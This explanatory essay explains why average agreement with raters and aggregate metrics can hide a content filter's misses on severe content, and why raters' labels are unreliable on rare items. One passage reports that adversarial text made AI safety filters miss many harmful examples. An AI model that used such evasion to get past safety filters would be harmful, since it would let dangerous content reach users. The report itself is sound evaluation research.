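# Why average agreement with raters can mislead about a content filter's safety value

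## What does a content filter do, and what does "agreement with raters" measure?

A content filter is a classifier that scores each post, image or chat message and flags it for blocking or review when the score passes a threshold. Social networks, newspaper comment sections and AI chat services run filters because they carry far more material than moderators could read. One of the best known is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built to score comments for toxicity. Publishers and platforms use it in moderation, and researchers use it so widely that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day of service.

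Developers usually judge a filter by how closely its output matches raters' opinions across a whole test set. Raters are the people who label items for harm or severity. This is a sensible test for everyday rudeness. But many services run a filter mainly to catch severe content, the small class of items that do the most harm when missed, such as child sexual abuse material or a credible threat to life. These items make up a tiny share of a typical test set. Whether a close match with raters shows how well a filter handles them depends on what the match measures.

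### From score to decision

When a service passes a chat message to a content filter, the filter returns a number, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The glossary in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), from the UK's communications regulator Ofcom, calls this number a "confidence score" and the minimum score that a service accepts a "confidence threshold". The filter flags this message if the threshold is 0.7, but lets it through if the threshold is 0.9, and then nobody reviews it unless a user reports it.

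Each service decides what happens to flagged content. It might automatically block everything that scores above 0.95 and send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human moderator. Under UK law, a service ordered to use accredited detection technology can comply by using the technology alone or alongside moderators.

Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* advises more human review where a service has set its technology to catch as much as possible, because the technology then also flags more innocent material. Ofcom wrote that advice for hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of images already known to be illegal, but the reasoning also applies to a filter with a low threshold.

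### Counting right and wrong decisions

Each decision has one of four outcomes. The table gives them for an invented batch of 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Filter flags the message | Filter lets the message through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | True positive: 80 | False negative, or miss: 20 |
| Harmless message | False positive, or false alarm: 100 | True negative: 9,800 |

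Four rates come out of these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 80/100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 80/180, or 44%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags: false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 100/9,900, or about 1%.
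- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: 100/10,000, or 1%.

More than half of what this filter flags is harmless, even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Precision therefore depends on the prevalence of harmful messages as well as on the filter. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, and the filter's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would drop from 44% to about 7%.

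Prevalence in a test set can also be far from prevalence in real traffic, because whoever builds the set chooses its prevalence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several language models, uses comments from one of Jigsaw's public datasets. Its test set contains 1,000 comments drawn at random from each of four bands, based on the share of annotators who marked the comment as toxic (under a quarter, a quarter to a half, and so on). A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it as toxic, so every comment in the upper two bands is toxic and prevalence is exactly 50%. This design is reasonable for comparing methods, but precision figures from it would not carry over to a live comment section.

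A filter's recall and false-positive rate both depend on the threshold the service sets, so a recall figure applies only at a particular threshold. An operating point is a threshold together with the recall and false-positive rate it produces. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary, describes the usual result, in which a tool tuned to catch more of its target also catches more material that it should have left alone.

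### Where the labels come from

All of these counts depend on knowing which messages are harmful. In a test set, raters make that judgment using either a written policy or a scale. For terrorism and child sexual abuse content in the UK, statute sets the standard. A service must decide whether it has reasonable grounds to infer that an item amounts to one of the listed offences.

Toxicity has no legal definition, so researchers give raters a short definition and a scale. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a typical example, raters read a definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They then labeled each comment "very toxic" (−2), "toxic" (−1), "unsure" (0) or "not toxic" (1). Three pools of raters labeled the same 25,500 comments, and each comment received five ratings from each pool, for a total of 15.

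Those 15 answers are rarely identical. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", all five raters agreed on only 28%. Most tests need one answer per item, so developers merge the ratings into an aggregated label, usually in one of two ways.

Majority voting reduces the annotators' judgments to a yes or a no. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a set of Wikipedia comments in which Jigsaw's label is 1 if most annotators found the comment toxic and 0 otherwise. A comment that every annotator found toxic therefore gets the same label as one that only a slim majority found toxic.

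Averaging keeps more of the spread in ratings. In another Jigsaw dataset, the label is the proportion of annotators who objected to the comment. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) points out that the number of annotators per comment ranged from 3 to 4,936. If one annotator out of three objects, the comment gets 0.33. If 100 out of 1,000 object, it gets 0.10, so the first comment looks about three times as toxic because of one person's opinion.

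Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, use American obscenity law to defend treating a crowd's average opinion as the right target. Since *Roth v. United States* in 1957, the Supreme Court has judged obscenity by the standards of a hypothetical average person. On this view, the mean opinion defines toxicity rather than estimating some hidden fact about it. That position is coherent for offensiveness, where harm and perception are closely tied. It fits less well where the harm lies outside the rater's reaction, as with a threat that someone intends to carry out.

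### Three forms of agreement

Once labels exist, developers have several ways to measure how well a filter matches them.

The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy against the aggregated label, which is the share of test items where the filter's classification as harmful or harmless, at a fixed threshold, matches the label. In the invented batch, accuracy is (80 + 9,800)/10,000, or 98.8%. This figure should be interpreted carefully, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 99%.

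Correlation with the mean rating does not use a threshold. The developer averages the raters' answers for each item and measures how closely the filter's scores rise and fall with those averages. The usual measure is Pearson's coefficient, which is the covariance of the scores and mean ratings divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The coefficient depends only on the relative positions of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but could change which items the filter flags at a fixed threshold.

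Pairwise agreement goes back to the individual judgements. Raters see two items and say which is worse, and the developer counts how often the filter gives the higher score to the item that the rater picked:

pairwise agreement = (judgements that the filter's scores reproduce) / (all judgements)

A filter that scored at random would get about 50% on this measure, which is what "average agreement" most often means. ROC AUC, PR AUC and F1 differ from it because they all start from a fixed division of items into harmful and harmless.

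### Jigsaw's severity contest

The best-known use of pairwise agreement is a contest that Jigsaw ran in 2021 and 2022 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. The contest offered $50,000 in prizes and had an entry deadline of 31 January 2022, according to SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2021). Entrants had to score the severity of about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

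In the contest text, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, Jigsaw explained why it had annotators compare pairs of comments. People find it hard to judge whether a single comment is toxic or innocuous, and each person has their own threshold. Jigsaw had previously settled these disagreements by majority vote, but it accepted the researchers' criticism that voting discards meaningful information. Choosing the worse of two comments is easier, and annotators agree much more when one is obviously worse.

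Narimanzadeh and colleagues offer a small model that shows why this works. A comment has observable features X₁, X₂ and so on (the number of swear words, for instance), and each rater gives every feature a personal weight ω. The toxicity that the rater perceives is the weighted sum

θ = X₁ω₁ + X₂ω₂ + …

The rater answers yes or no by comparing θ with a personal threshold. If two raters both perceive a comment at 0.6, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other has a threshold of 0.7, they will give it opposite labels. Both will still say it is worse than a comment at 0.3, because that comparison doesn't depend on their thresholds. In the paper's simulations, labels built from comparisons beat majority votes under most conditions in which raters differed.

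Comparing pairs doesn't remove every source of disagreement. Two raters can still rank the same pair in opposite orders if one gives more weight to slurs and the other to threats. Under the model, a rater also can't reliably order two comments whose values of θ are very close. Jigsaw similarly noted that people often pick at random when shown two innocuous comments.

*Build a Toxic Comment Classifier with RoBERTa and PyTorch Lightning* (Dutta, 2021) reproduces the scoring rule. The test data contained about 200,000 ratings of comment pairs. An entry earned 1 for each rating whose order its scores matched and 0 otherwise, and the mean of these values was its Average Agreement with Annotators. Every rating counted equally, whether the pair compared an insult with a death threat or two dull remarks with each other. Jigsaw chose this deliberately because it wanted a ranking from innocuous to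 outrageous in which "the middle matters as much as the extremes".

No entry could have reached 100%. Several annotators often rated the same pair, and they sometimes ordered it differently. An entry gives each comment one score, so it can match only one ordering of any pair. If two annotators out of three think comment A is worse, an entry can match at most two of the three on that pair. Suppose three annotators rate every pair, agree on 60% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. The highest possible agreement is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 87%. Circular judgements lower it further. If A is judged worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of scores can match more than two of the three judgements.

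We can't tell how much of an entry's shortfall is due to the model unless we know the ceiling. If the ceiling were 87%, an entry that matched 80% of the ratings would be 20 points short of perfect agreement but only 7 points short of the best possible result.

A model's agreement with raters also depends on which pairs it is tested on. maze508 (2022), in *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, who finished 40th of 2,302, reports agreement of about 70% for transformer models (neural networks of the kind behind today's language models) on the validation pairs that Jigsaw had released for practice. Simpler linear models, which add up a weight for each word, reached 65% to 68%. But on the test pairs behind Kaggle's public ranking, the linear models did well and the transformers did badly.

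### What average agreement is good for

Average agreement has several advantages. It is cheap to measure. Once Jigsaw had paid for its ratings, anyone who had them could test another model for the price of running it. It also requires no threshold, so a developer can compare two models before any service has decided how many false alarms it will tolerate. And because ordinary content is plentiful, the comparison can detect small differences. If the 200,000 ratings were independent, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. They aren't quite independent, since the same comments recur, but a difference of half a percentage point between models would still be meaningful.

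Scores from smaller samples are less dependable. During the contest, Kaggle's public ranking used only 5% of the test data, and when the full ranking came out, most of the top 50 had climbed more than 1,000 places. Sampling noise was probably part of the reason. Jigsaw also supplied no training data, which may have contributed because, as maze508 describes, entrants had to guess what the hidden comments looked like.

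Average agreement is therefore a fair guide for choosing a model to sort a comment section by rudeness, but a service worried about severe content needs to know how much of that content gets through. Suppose that five of the 100 harmful messages in the invented batch were credible threats to life. The 20 harmful messages that the filter missed could include none of those threats or all five, and recall would be 80% and accuracy 98.8% in both cases.

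## How can a filter match raters on average and still miss the worst content?

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 items, of which 989,900 are harmless, 10,000 are mildly harmful (such as insults) and 100 are severely harmful. The service is choosing between two content filters, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless items.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild items flagged (of 10,000) | 9,000 | 8,000 |
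| Severe items flagged (of 100) | 50 | 95 |
| Harmless items flagged (of 989,900) | 9,899 | 9,899 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Precision | 47.8% | 45.0% |
| Recall | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.623 | 0.576 |

Filter A does better than Filter B on all four measures, yet it misses 50 severe items while B misses only 5. A's lead comes entirely from mild content. It flags 1,000 more mild items than B and 45 fewer severe ones, so it flags 955 more harmful items in total.

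The four wins also amount to only one piece of evidence. Both filters flag the same number of harmless items, so all four measures depend only on how many harmful items a filter flags. None of them accounts for severity, and B is the better filter if missing a severe item does more than about 22 times the harm of missing a mild one.

### Each severity class counts by its share

Recall over all harmful items is an average of the recall on each severity class, weighted by how common the class is:

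recall = (mild share × recall on mild items) + (severe share × recall on severe items)

In this example, 99% of the harmful items are mild and 1% are severe. Overall recall is therefore 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 0.896, for Filter A and 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.801, for Filter B. B's 45-point lead on severe content adds less than half a point to its overall recall, while A's 10-point lead on mild content adds almost ten. If A missed all 100 severe items, its recall would still be 89.1%. B would overtake A only if severe items made up more than about 18% of the harmful ones.

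Accuracy is even less sensitive because it also averages over the harmless items. Missing every severe item would lower a filter's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

ROC AUC splits in the same way. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmful item belongs to a given class with a probability equal to that class's share, so

ROC AUC = (mild share × AUC on mild items) + (severe share × AUC on severe items)

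where each class AUC compares that class alone with the harmless items. Take a filter with an AUC of 0.98 on mild items and 0.50 on severe ones, which means that it ranks severe items against harmless ones no better than a coin toss. Its overall AUC is 0.975. Another filter with 0.97 on mild items and 0.999 on severe ones gets 0.970, and so looks slightly worse.

Pairwise agreement weights each kind of pair by its share of all pairs. If 1% of the comments in a test set are severe and the developer draws pairs at random, about 2% of the pairs contain a severe comment. A filter that ordered all of those pairs wrongly would lose about two percentage points of agreement. That gap would be easy to detect in a contest as large as Jigsaw's, but the overall score wouldn't show which pairs caused it.

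Researchers in medical imaging ran into this problem with real patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its ROC AUC was 0.87 overall. On X-rays that showed a chest drain it was 0.94, and on those without a drain it was 0.77. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung images in the test set. (With those shares the formula gives an overall AUC of 0.91, so the three figures may not rest on exactly the same images.)

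The formula holds however the harmful items are divided, including by the demographic group they target. Developers could therefore report results for each class separately, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how language models handle rare material, finds that standard leaderboards rarely do.

### Correlation depends on the rating scale

Correlation with raters' scores has no fixed weight for severe items. Their weight depends on the numbers that the scale assigns to them.

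Suppose raters give harmless items 0, mild items 1 and severe items 3. A filter gives the harmless and mild items the same scores as the raters, but scores all 100 severe items 0. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings is still 0.957, even though it misses all the severe content at any threshold above 0.

Because nearly all items are rated 0, the correlation is close to the square root of the mild items' share of the sum of squared ratings. The mild items contribute 10,000 × 1², or 10,000, and the severe items contribute 100 × 3², or 900, so the square root is √(10,000/10,900), or about 0.958. If raters give severe items 10 instead of 3, those items contribute 100 × 10², or 10,000, which is half of the total, and the correlation falls to 0.705.

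| Rating given to severe items | Correlation of the same filter with the ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.957 |
| 10 | 0.705 |
| 100 | 0.098 |

Every row uses the same filter, which misses the same 100 items. Common toxicity labels belong near the top of the table because the four-point scale described earlier puts "very toxic" only one step beyond "toxic", and a majority vote gives both a 1. Whether a correlation of 0.95 is reassuring depends partly on how far apart the scale places an insult and a threat to life.

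### When the average is a good guide

The problem disappears if the filter that catches more mild content always catches more severe content too, because the filter with the best average then also has the best severe recall. Filters A and B are invented to break this pattern, so whether the problem arises in practice depends on how real filters behave.

Severe content is often blatant, so there is good reason to expect filters to detect it more reliably than milder content. A post that promises to kill a named person contains clearer signs of harm than a sarcastic put-down does. To test this, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, built a set of 988 AI-written responses to harmful requests, with expert labels for severity. For invasion of privacy, for example, level 1 covers general discussion and level 4 covers instructions that someone could act on. Seven models, including their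 own, classified the responses as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage that each model detected.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
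| LlamaGuard2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 |

Every model detected far more at level 4 than at levels 1 and 2. The models also rank in the same order at level 2 as at level 4, so a service that chose the model that did best on fairly mild content would also have chosen the best model for the worst content.

This is good evidence for trusting the average, but I would discount it for two reasons. First, it consists of detection rates on harmful responses, without matching false-positive rates. A model that flags everything more readily will rank higher at every severity level, whereas Filters A and B raise the same number of false alarms. Second, the severity rubric gives weight to graphic description, practical detail and open endorsement of harm, which make a response easier to recognise, so severe responses are blatant partly by definition.

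Detection doesn't always rise with severity. LlamaGuard2 caught 73.4% of level 3 responses but only 65.6% of level 4. LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard also did worse at level 4, but by less than three points, which could be chance with roughly 250 responses per level. Yin and colleagues suspect gaps in the training data, since WildGuard's examples fall mostly into levels 3 and 4. That would explain weak detection of mild responses better than it explains the drop at level 4.

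A service also cannot count on the worst responses getting the highest scores. The test set has 279 requests, each with several responses of different severity. LlamaGuard3's probabilities of "unsafe" did not follow the order of severity for 56 of these requests, and BingoGuard's did not for 80. Raising the threshold can therefore make a filter miss a severe response while still flagging a milder one.

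Later studies find a similar but less regular pattern. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) tested three models on judging sensitive content in mobile apps from screenshots and descriptions. Recall was 46% to 55% on strong content and 5% to 34% on mild content. But Apple's labels combine intensity with frequency, so "strong" content may be easier to find because there is more of it.

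Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, compared six methods on posts about antagonism between men and women. Five of the six had higher recall on high-risk posts than on low-risk or mid-risk ones under the original moderation policy, but only three did after a policy change. In both studies, an item counts as found only if the model also gets its severity right, so a high-risk post labeled mid-risk counts as a miss, even though a service would probably have acted on it.

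How well a model catches serious cases on X-rays depends heavily on whether those cases are also obvious. A hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined detected 99.6% of severely displaced fractures and 90.0% of subtle ones. But with collapsed lungs, the dangerous cases were harder to detect.

### When severe content is harder to detect

People who post the worst material have the most reason to disguise it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how social media users routinely invent euphemisms and altered spellings to avoid moderation. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful teen videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, identifies 13 types of coded language in 1,755 videos. Both works show that a filter trained on explicit wording will miss some of what users mean, though neither shows that severe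 content is more heavily disguised than mild content.

A study of online grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, provides more direct evidence. Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, trained a small language model to score short stretches of chat by how many grooming strategies they contained. They used conversations with real victims, with police officers and with adult decoys posing as children. The mean squared error was similar for the three groups, between 3.2 and 3.6, but it was between 6.6 and 9.1 on severe-risk chats. Many of the badly scored messages contained nothing sexually explicit and looked harmless out of context.

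Part of that gap may be statistical, because a model that pulls its estimates toward the average makes its largest errors on extreme cases. A companion study, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025), avoids this problem by sorting chats into three classes. F1 was 0.83 to 0.90 for moderate risk, 0.26 to 0.49 for significant risk and 0.53 to 0.82 for severe risk. Severe chats were harder to classify than moderate ones, but significant-risk chats were the hardest. Both studies used small, older models, and newer ones may handle indirect language better.

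Error rates can also differ between kinds of content because some are scarce in the training data. Standard training minimises average error, so it gives rare content little weight, as average recall does. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) constructs a simple case in which, as the rare subclasses' share of the data approaches zero, accuracy on the worst subclass falls roughly in proportion. Training that minimises error on the worst subclass instead keeps accuracy close to 100%, but the developer must know which examples belong to which subclass. Giving rare examples more weight won't help where the content is inherently hard to tell from harmless material.

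LlamaGuard, Meta's series of filters for AI chat, suggests that a filter's average score can improve more than its score on a severe category. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions on 23 categories of harm drawn from Instagram's rules. Average F1 doubled from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. Misinformation had one of the largest gains, from 0.045 to 0.692, while child sexual exploitation, one of the gravest categories, improved only modestly or inconsistently.

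Filters can also miss harmful content when it takes an unfamiliar form. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five leading filters had all flagged and added text designed to fool the filters. WildGuard then missed 20% of the examples, and one version of IBM's Granite Guardian missed 93%. However, among categories based on the EU's AI Act, the attacks succeeded less often on prohibited practices, the most serious category, than on less strictly regulated ones. The researchers attribute this to the clearer meaning of the prohibited categories.

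How easily a filter detects harmful content can also depend more on the content's medium than on its severity. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) studied the labels that the social network Bluesky applied to posts in 2025. Software labelled pornographic images within a median of 5.5 seconds, while labelling threats took a median of 10.8 days because moderators do it by hand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found ten harmful posts of the kinds that software labels, and Bluesky had caught six of them. They also found 17 of the kinds that moderators label, which include rudeness and intolerance as well as threats, and Bluesky had caught none of these.

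Severe content is also a mixture of such forms, so recall on severe content can mislead in the same way as overall recall. If 90 of the 100 severe items in the opening example were explicit threats and 10 were coded grooming messages, a filter that caught every threat and no grooming would have 90% recall on severe content.

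## How far can raters' labels be trusted on severe content?

Severe recall counts only content that raters recognised as severe. If they mistake a coded grooming message for small talk, the test set records it as harmless. A filter is then penalised for catching the message, which counts as a false positive, but not for missing it. Developers usually check their labels by measuring how often raters agree, but the simplest version of this check reveals almost nothing about how reliable the labels are on rare content.

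### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 messages. Each flags 10 as severe, and five of those are the same.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 1 doesn't flag | 5 | 985 |

The two raters agree on 990 of 1,000 messages, or 99%, yet each misses half of the messages the other flags. Even if each had flagged 10 messages at random, they would have agreed on about 98%.

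Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same flagging rate but chose messages at random. Here it is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9802. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa is a similar measure for three or more raters.

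Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found the same gap in real data. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets. Raw agreement was above 97% for both scams and adult content, but kappa, averaged across eight languages, was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Scams were harder to label consistently and rarer. A sample of 240,000 tweets contained 147 scam tweets and 1,269 with adult content.

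Kappa falls as harmful items become rarer, even if the raters' skill doesn't change. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa is about 0.80 when half the items are harmful, but about 0.42 when only 1% are.

| Prevalence of harmful items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
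| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 |

A kappa from a balanced test set therefore can't be compared with one from real traffic. But the low values on real traffic also reflect a real problem with the labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about 8% of the items that either rater flags are harmful, because harmless items are so common that even a low error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones.

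Such slips can distort severe recall too. In the earlier example of a million items with 100 severe ones, suppose raters find all 100 but also label one in every 10,000 harmless items as severe. That adds about 100 harmless items to the severe class, so a filter that flagged exactly the 100 truly severe items would appear to have a severe recall of about 50%.

A developer can keep the many harmless items from inflating agreement by measuring what share of one rater's flags the other rater also made, which is 50% in the first example. Developers can also test raters on cases whose correct labels are already known. Tonneau and colleagues hid four such cases in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and a rater who missed any of them had to label the batch again. This catches inattention, but it won't show whether raters understand coded language unless some of the hidden cases use it.

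### Separating slips from opinions

Two raters can disagree because they hold different opinions or because one of them slipped. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, separated these causes by looking at raters who had labelled the same item more than once. Jigsaw's toxicity data contains 100,696 such repeated labels. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how often raters slip. A rater's stable opinion is the label they would give most often if they judged the same comment many times with no memory of earlier answers. If they depart from it with probability f, two of their labels for that comment will differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. The researchers grouped comments by how divided the raters were and estimated f for each group. In the group containing comments that 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted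 themselves 29.1% of the time, so f was about 17.6%.
2. Remove the slips. If a share p of raters called a comment toxic, the share whose stable opinion is "toxic" is (p − f)/(1 − 2f). For p = 60%, this comes to about 65%.
3. Draw ten stable opinions for each comment, in proportion to the corrected shares.
4. Compare the filter's prediction with each of the ten opinions and compute the usual metrics.

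The researchers applied this to a model built on a popular design from one of Jigsaw's Kaggle contests, and to an imaginary perfect predictor that always gives the majority label.

| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, against aggregated labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Model, against stable opinions | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Perfect predictor, against aggregated labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
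| Perfect predictor, against stable opinions | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The perfect predictor flags every comment that most raters consider toxic, but its recall on individual raters' "toxic" opinions is only 49%. The other 51% of those opinions are about comments that most raters found acceptable.

Gordon and colleagues describe the perfect predictor's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. That is true of accuracy, but a filter can get higher recall by flagging more comments, as the real model narrowly did. A filter could also beat the perfect predictor's ROC AUC of 0.734 by ranking comments by the share of raters who object, because the perfect predictor outputs only yes or no.

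The size of the drop also depends on how much disagreement the researchers treat as slips. With no correction for slips, the perfect predictor's ROC AUC is 0.697. For datasets without repeated labels, they estimate the slip rate from how well a statistical model predicts each rater's answers from those of similar raters. On the Jigsaw data, this method gives a ROC AUC of 0.806 and a recall of 0.623.

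The validation used 577 comments that some raters had labelled at least three times, and took each rater's most frequent answer as their true opinion. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy on those true opinions, and 36% of the gap for ROC AUC. The estimated slip rate was 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%. The method assumes that opinions stay the same between repeats, that comments in the same group have similar slip rates, and that the raters resemble the service's users.

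These results don't measure performance on severe content. The method changes scores little where nearly everyone agrees. On a task about the meanings of ambiguous words, for example, the perfect predictor still scored 99.7%. If raters are unanimous about explicit death threats, the method will barely change a filter's score on those threats. But the study does undermine the common inference that people would agree with nearly all of a filter's decisions if it has a ROC AUC of 0.97 against aggregated labels.

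### Error or a difference of view?

Raters often disagree, but the measured rate of disagreement depends on which comments researchers choose. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and there was some disagreement on 85% of the comments. In the pilot, agreement was 90% on comments with the lowest scores from Perspective API, about 65% on those scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and 80% on those scored above 0.9. The researchers deliberately included many contested comments in the final sample, taking half of it from the range between 0.5 and 0.8 and only 5% from above 0.9.

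Even when raters all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. This matters for a service that sends threats to a specialist team.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes how researchers have moved from treating disagreement as noise to treating it as information about raters' perspectives. Recent studies support this shift in part. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disputes were only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Pairs of workers who chose different labels for these posts often highlighted much the same words, which suggests that they read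 the post the same way but set different thresholds for hate speech. With only three workers per post, the researchers couldn't rule out carelessness.

No rater called those borderline posts normal, so the dispute over whether they were hate speech or offensive wouldn't affect a filter that flags both. It would greatly affect a service that removes hate speech but leaves offensive posts up.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked raters to review their own disagreements about 47 English comments. The raters had answered several questions about each comment, such as whom it targeted and what it implied. They attributed between 2% and 21% of the answers to error, depending on the question. More often, the answers were compatible or rested on different but defensible readings. The sample is small and covers only comments whose basic classification the raters had agreed on. People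 may also be reluctant to call their own answers mistakes.

Some disagreement comes from raters misunderstanding the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted simple rules to each person's answers and compared them with rules fitted to expert labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't settle. Raters of different age groups and education levels also judged replies to misinformation differently.

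Each cause needs a different remedy. Clearer instructions would help the raters who judged the wrong message, and a more precise policy would settle whether changing the subject is acceptable. Neither would remove a real difference in values. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise from disagreement that persists.

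### How a majority vote can erase a threat

Most raters may lack the expertise to recognise a coded threat. Suppose that one rater in five understands a piece of slang that turns an ordinary sentence into a threat to kill. If five randomly chosen raters label the message, the chance that at least three recognise the threat is about 6%. With 15 raters, the chance that a majority recognise it drops to 0.4%. Adding raters gives a better estimate of what most people think, which in this case is that the message is harmless.

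Gordon and colleagues' correction wouldn't fix this message's label if the share of raters who objected were below the estimated slip rate, because it would treat all their objections as slips. An averaged label would reflect the threat slightly but still place the message among the mildest content. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), a study of harmful videos, reports a real compromise of this kind. One labeller took a video for parody and another found it indistinguishable from serious hate speech, so the researchers rated its severity as medium.

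Patton, Blandfort and colleagues' *Annotating Social Media Data From Vulnerable Populations* compares local experts' labels with graduate students' labels on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. It concludes that the labeling needs people who know the setting.

People in a targeted group may also have relevant knowledge. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that their judgements of possibly offensive text often differ from those of the majority. But they don't always see more harm. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did. For content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, when the two disagreed, each gave the higher rating about equally often. Replacing the majority's labels with the targeted group's would therefore add some "harmful" labels and remove others.

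The choice of raters can change many decisions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts how each rater would label a comment. A moderator chooses a "jury" of raters, and their predicted votes decide how the comment is classified. In the study, 18 moderators chose juries that included far more non-white and non-binary people than the original rater pool, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

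A simpler safeguard is to treat a message as possibly severe if any rater flags it. Five raters would then catch the coded threat from the example 67% of the time, and 15 raters would catch it 96% of the time. But this also produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, five raters together will flag almost 5% of them, which is far too many to accept without a second look.

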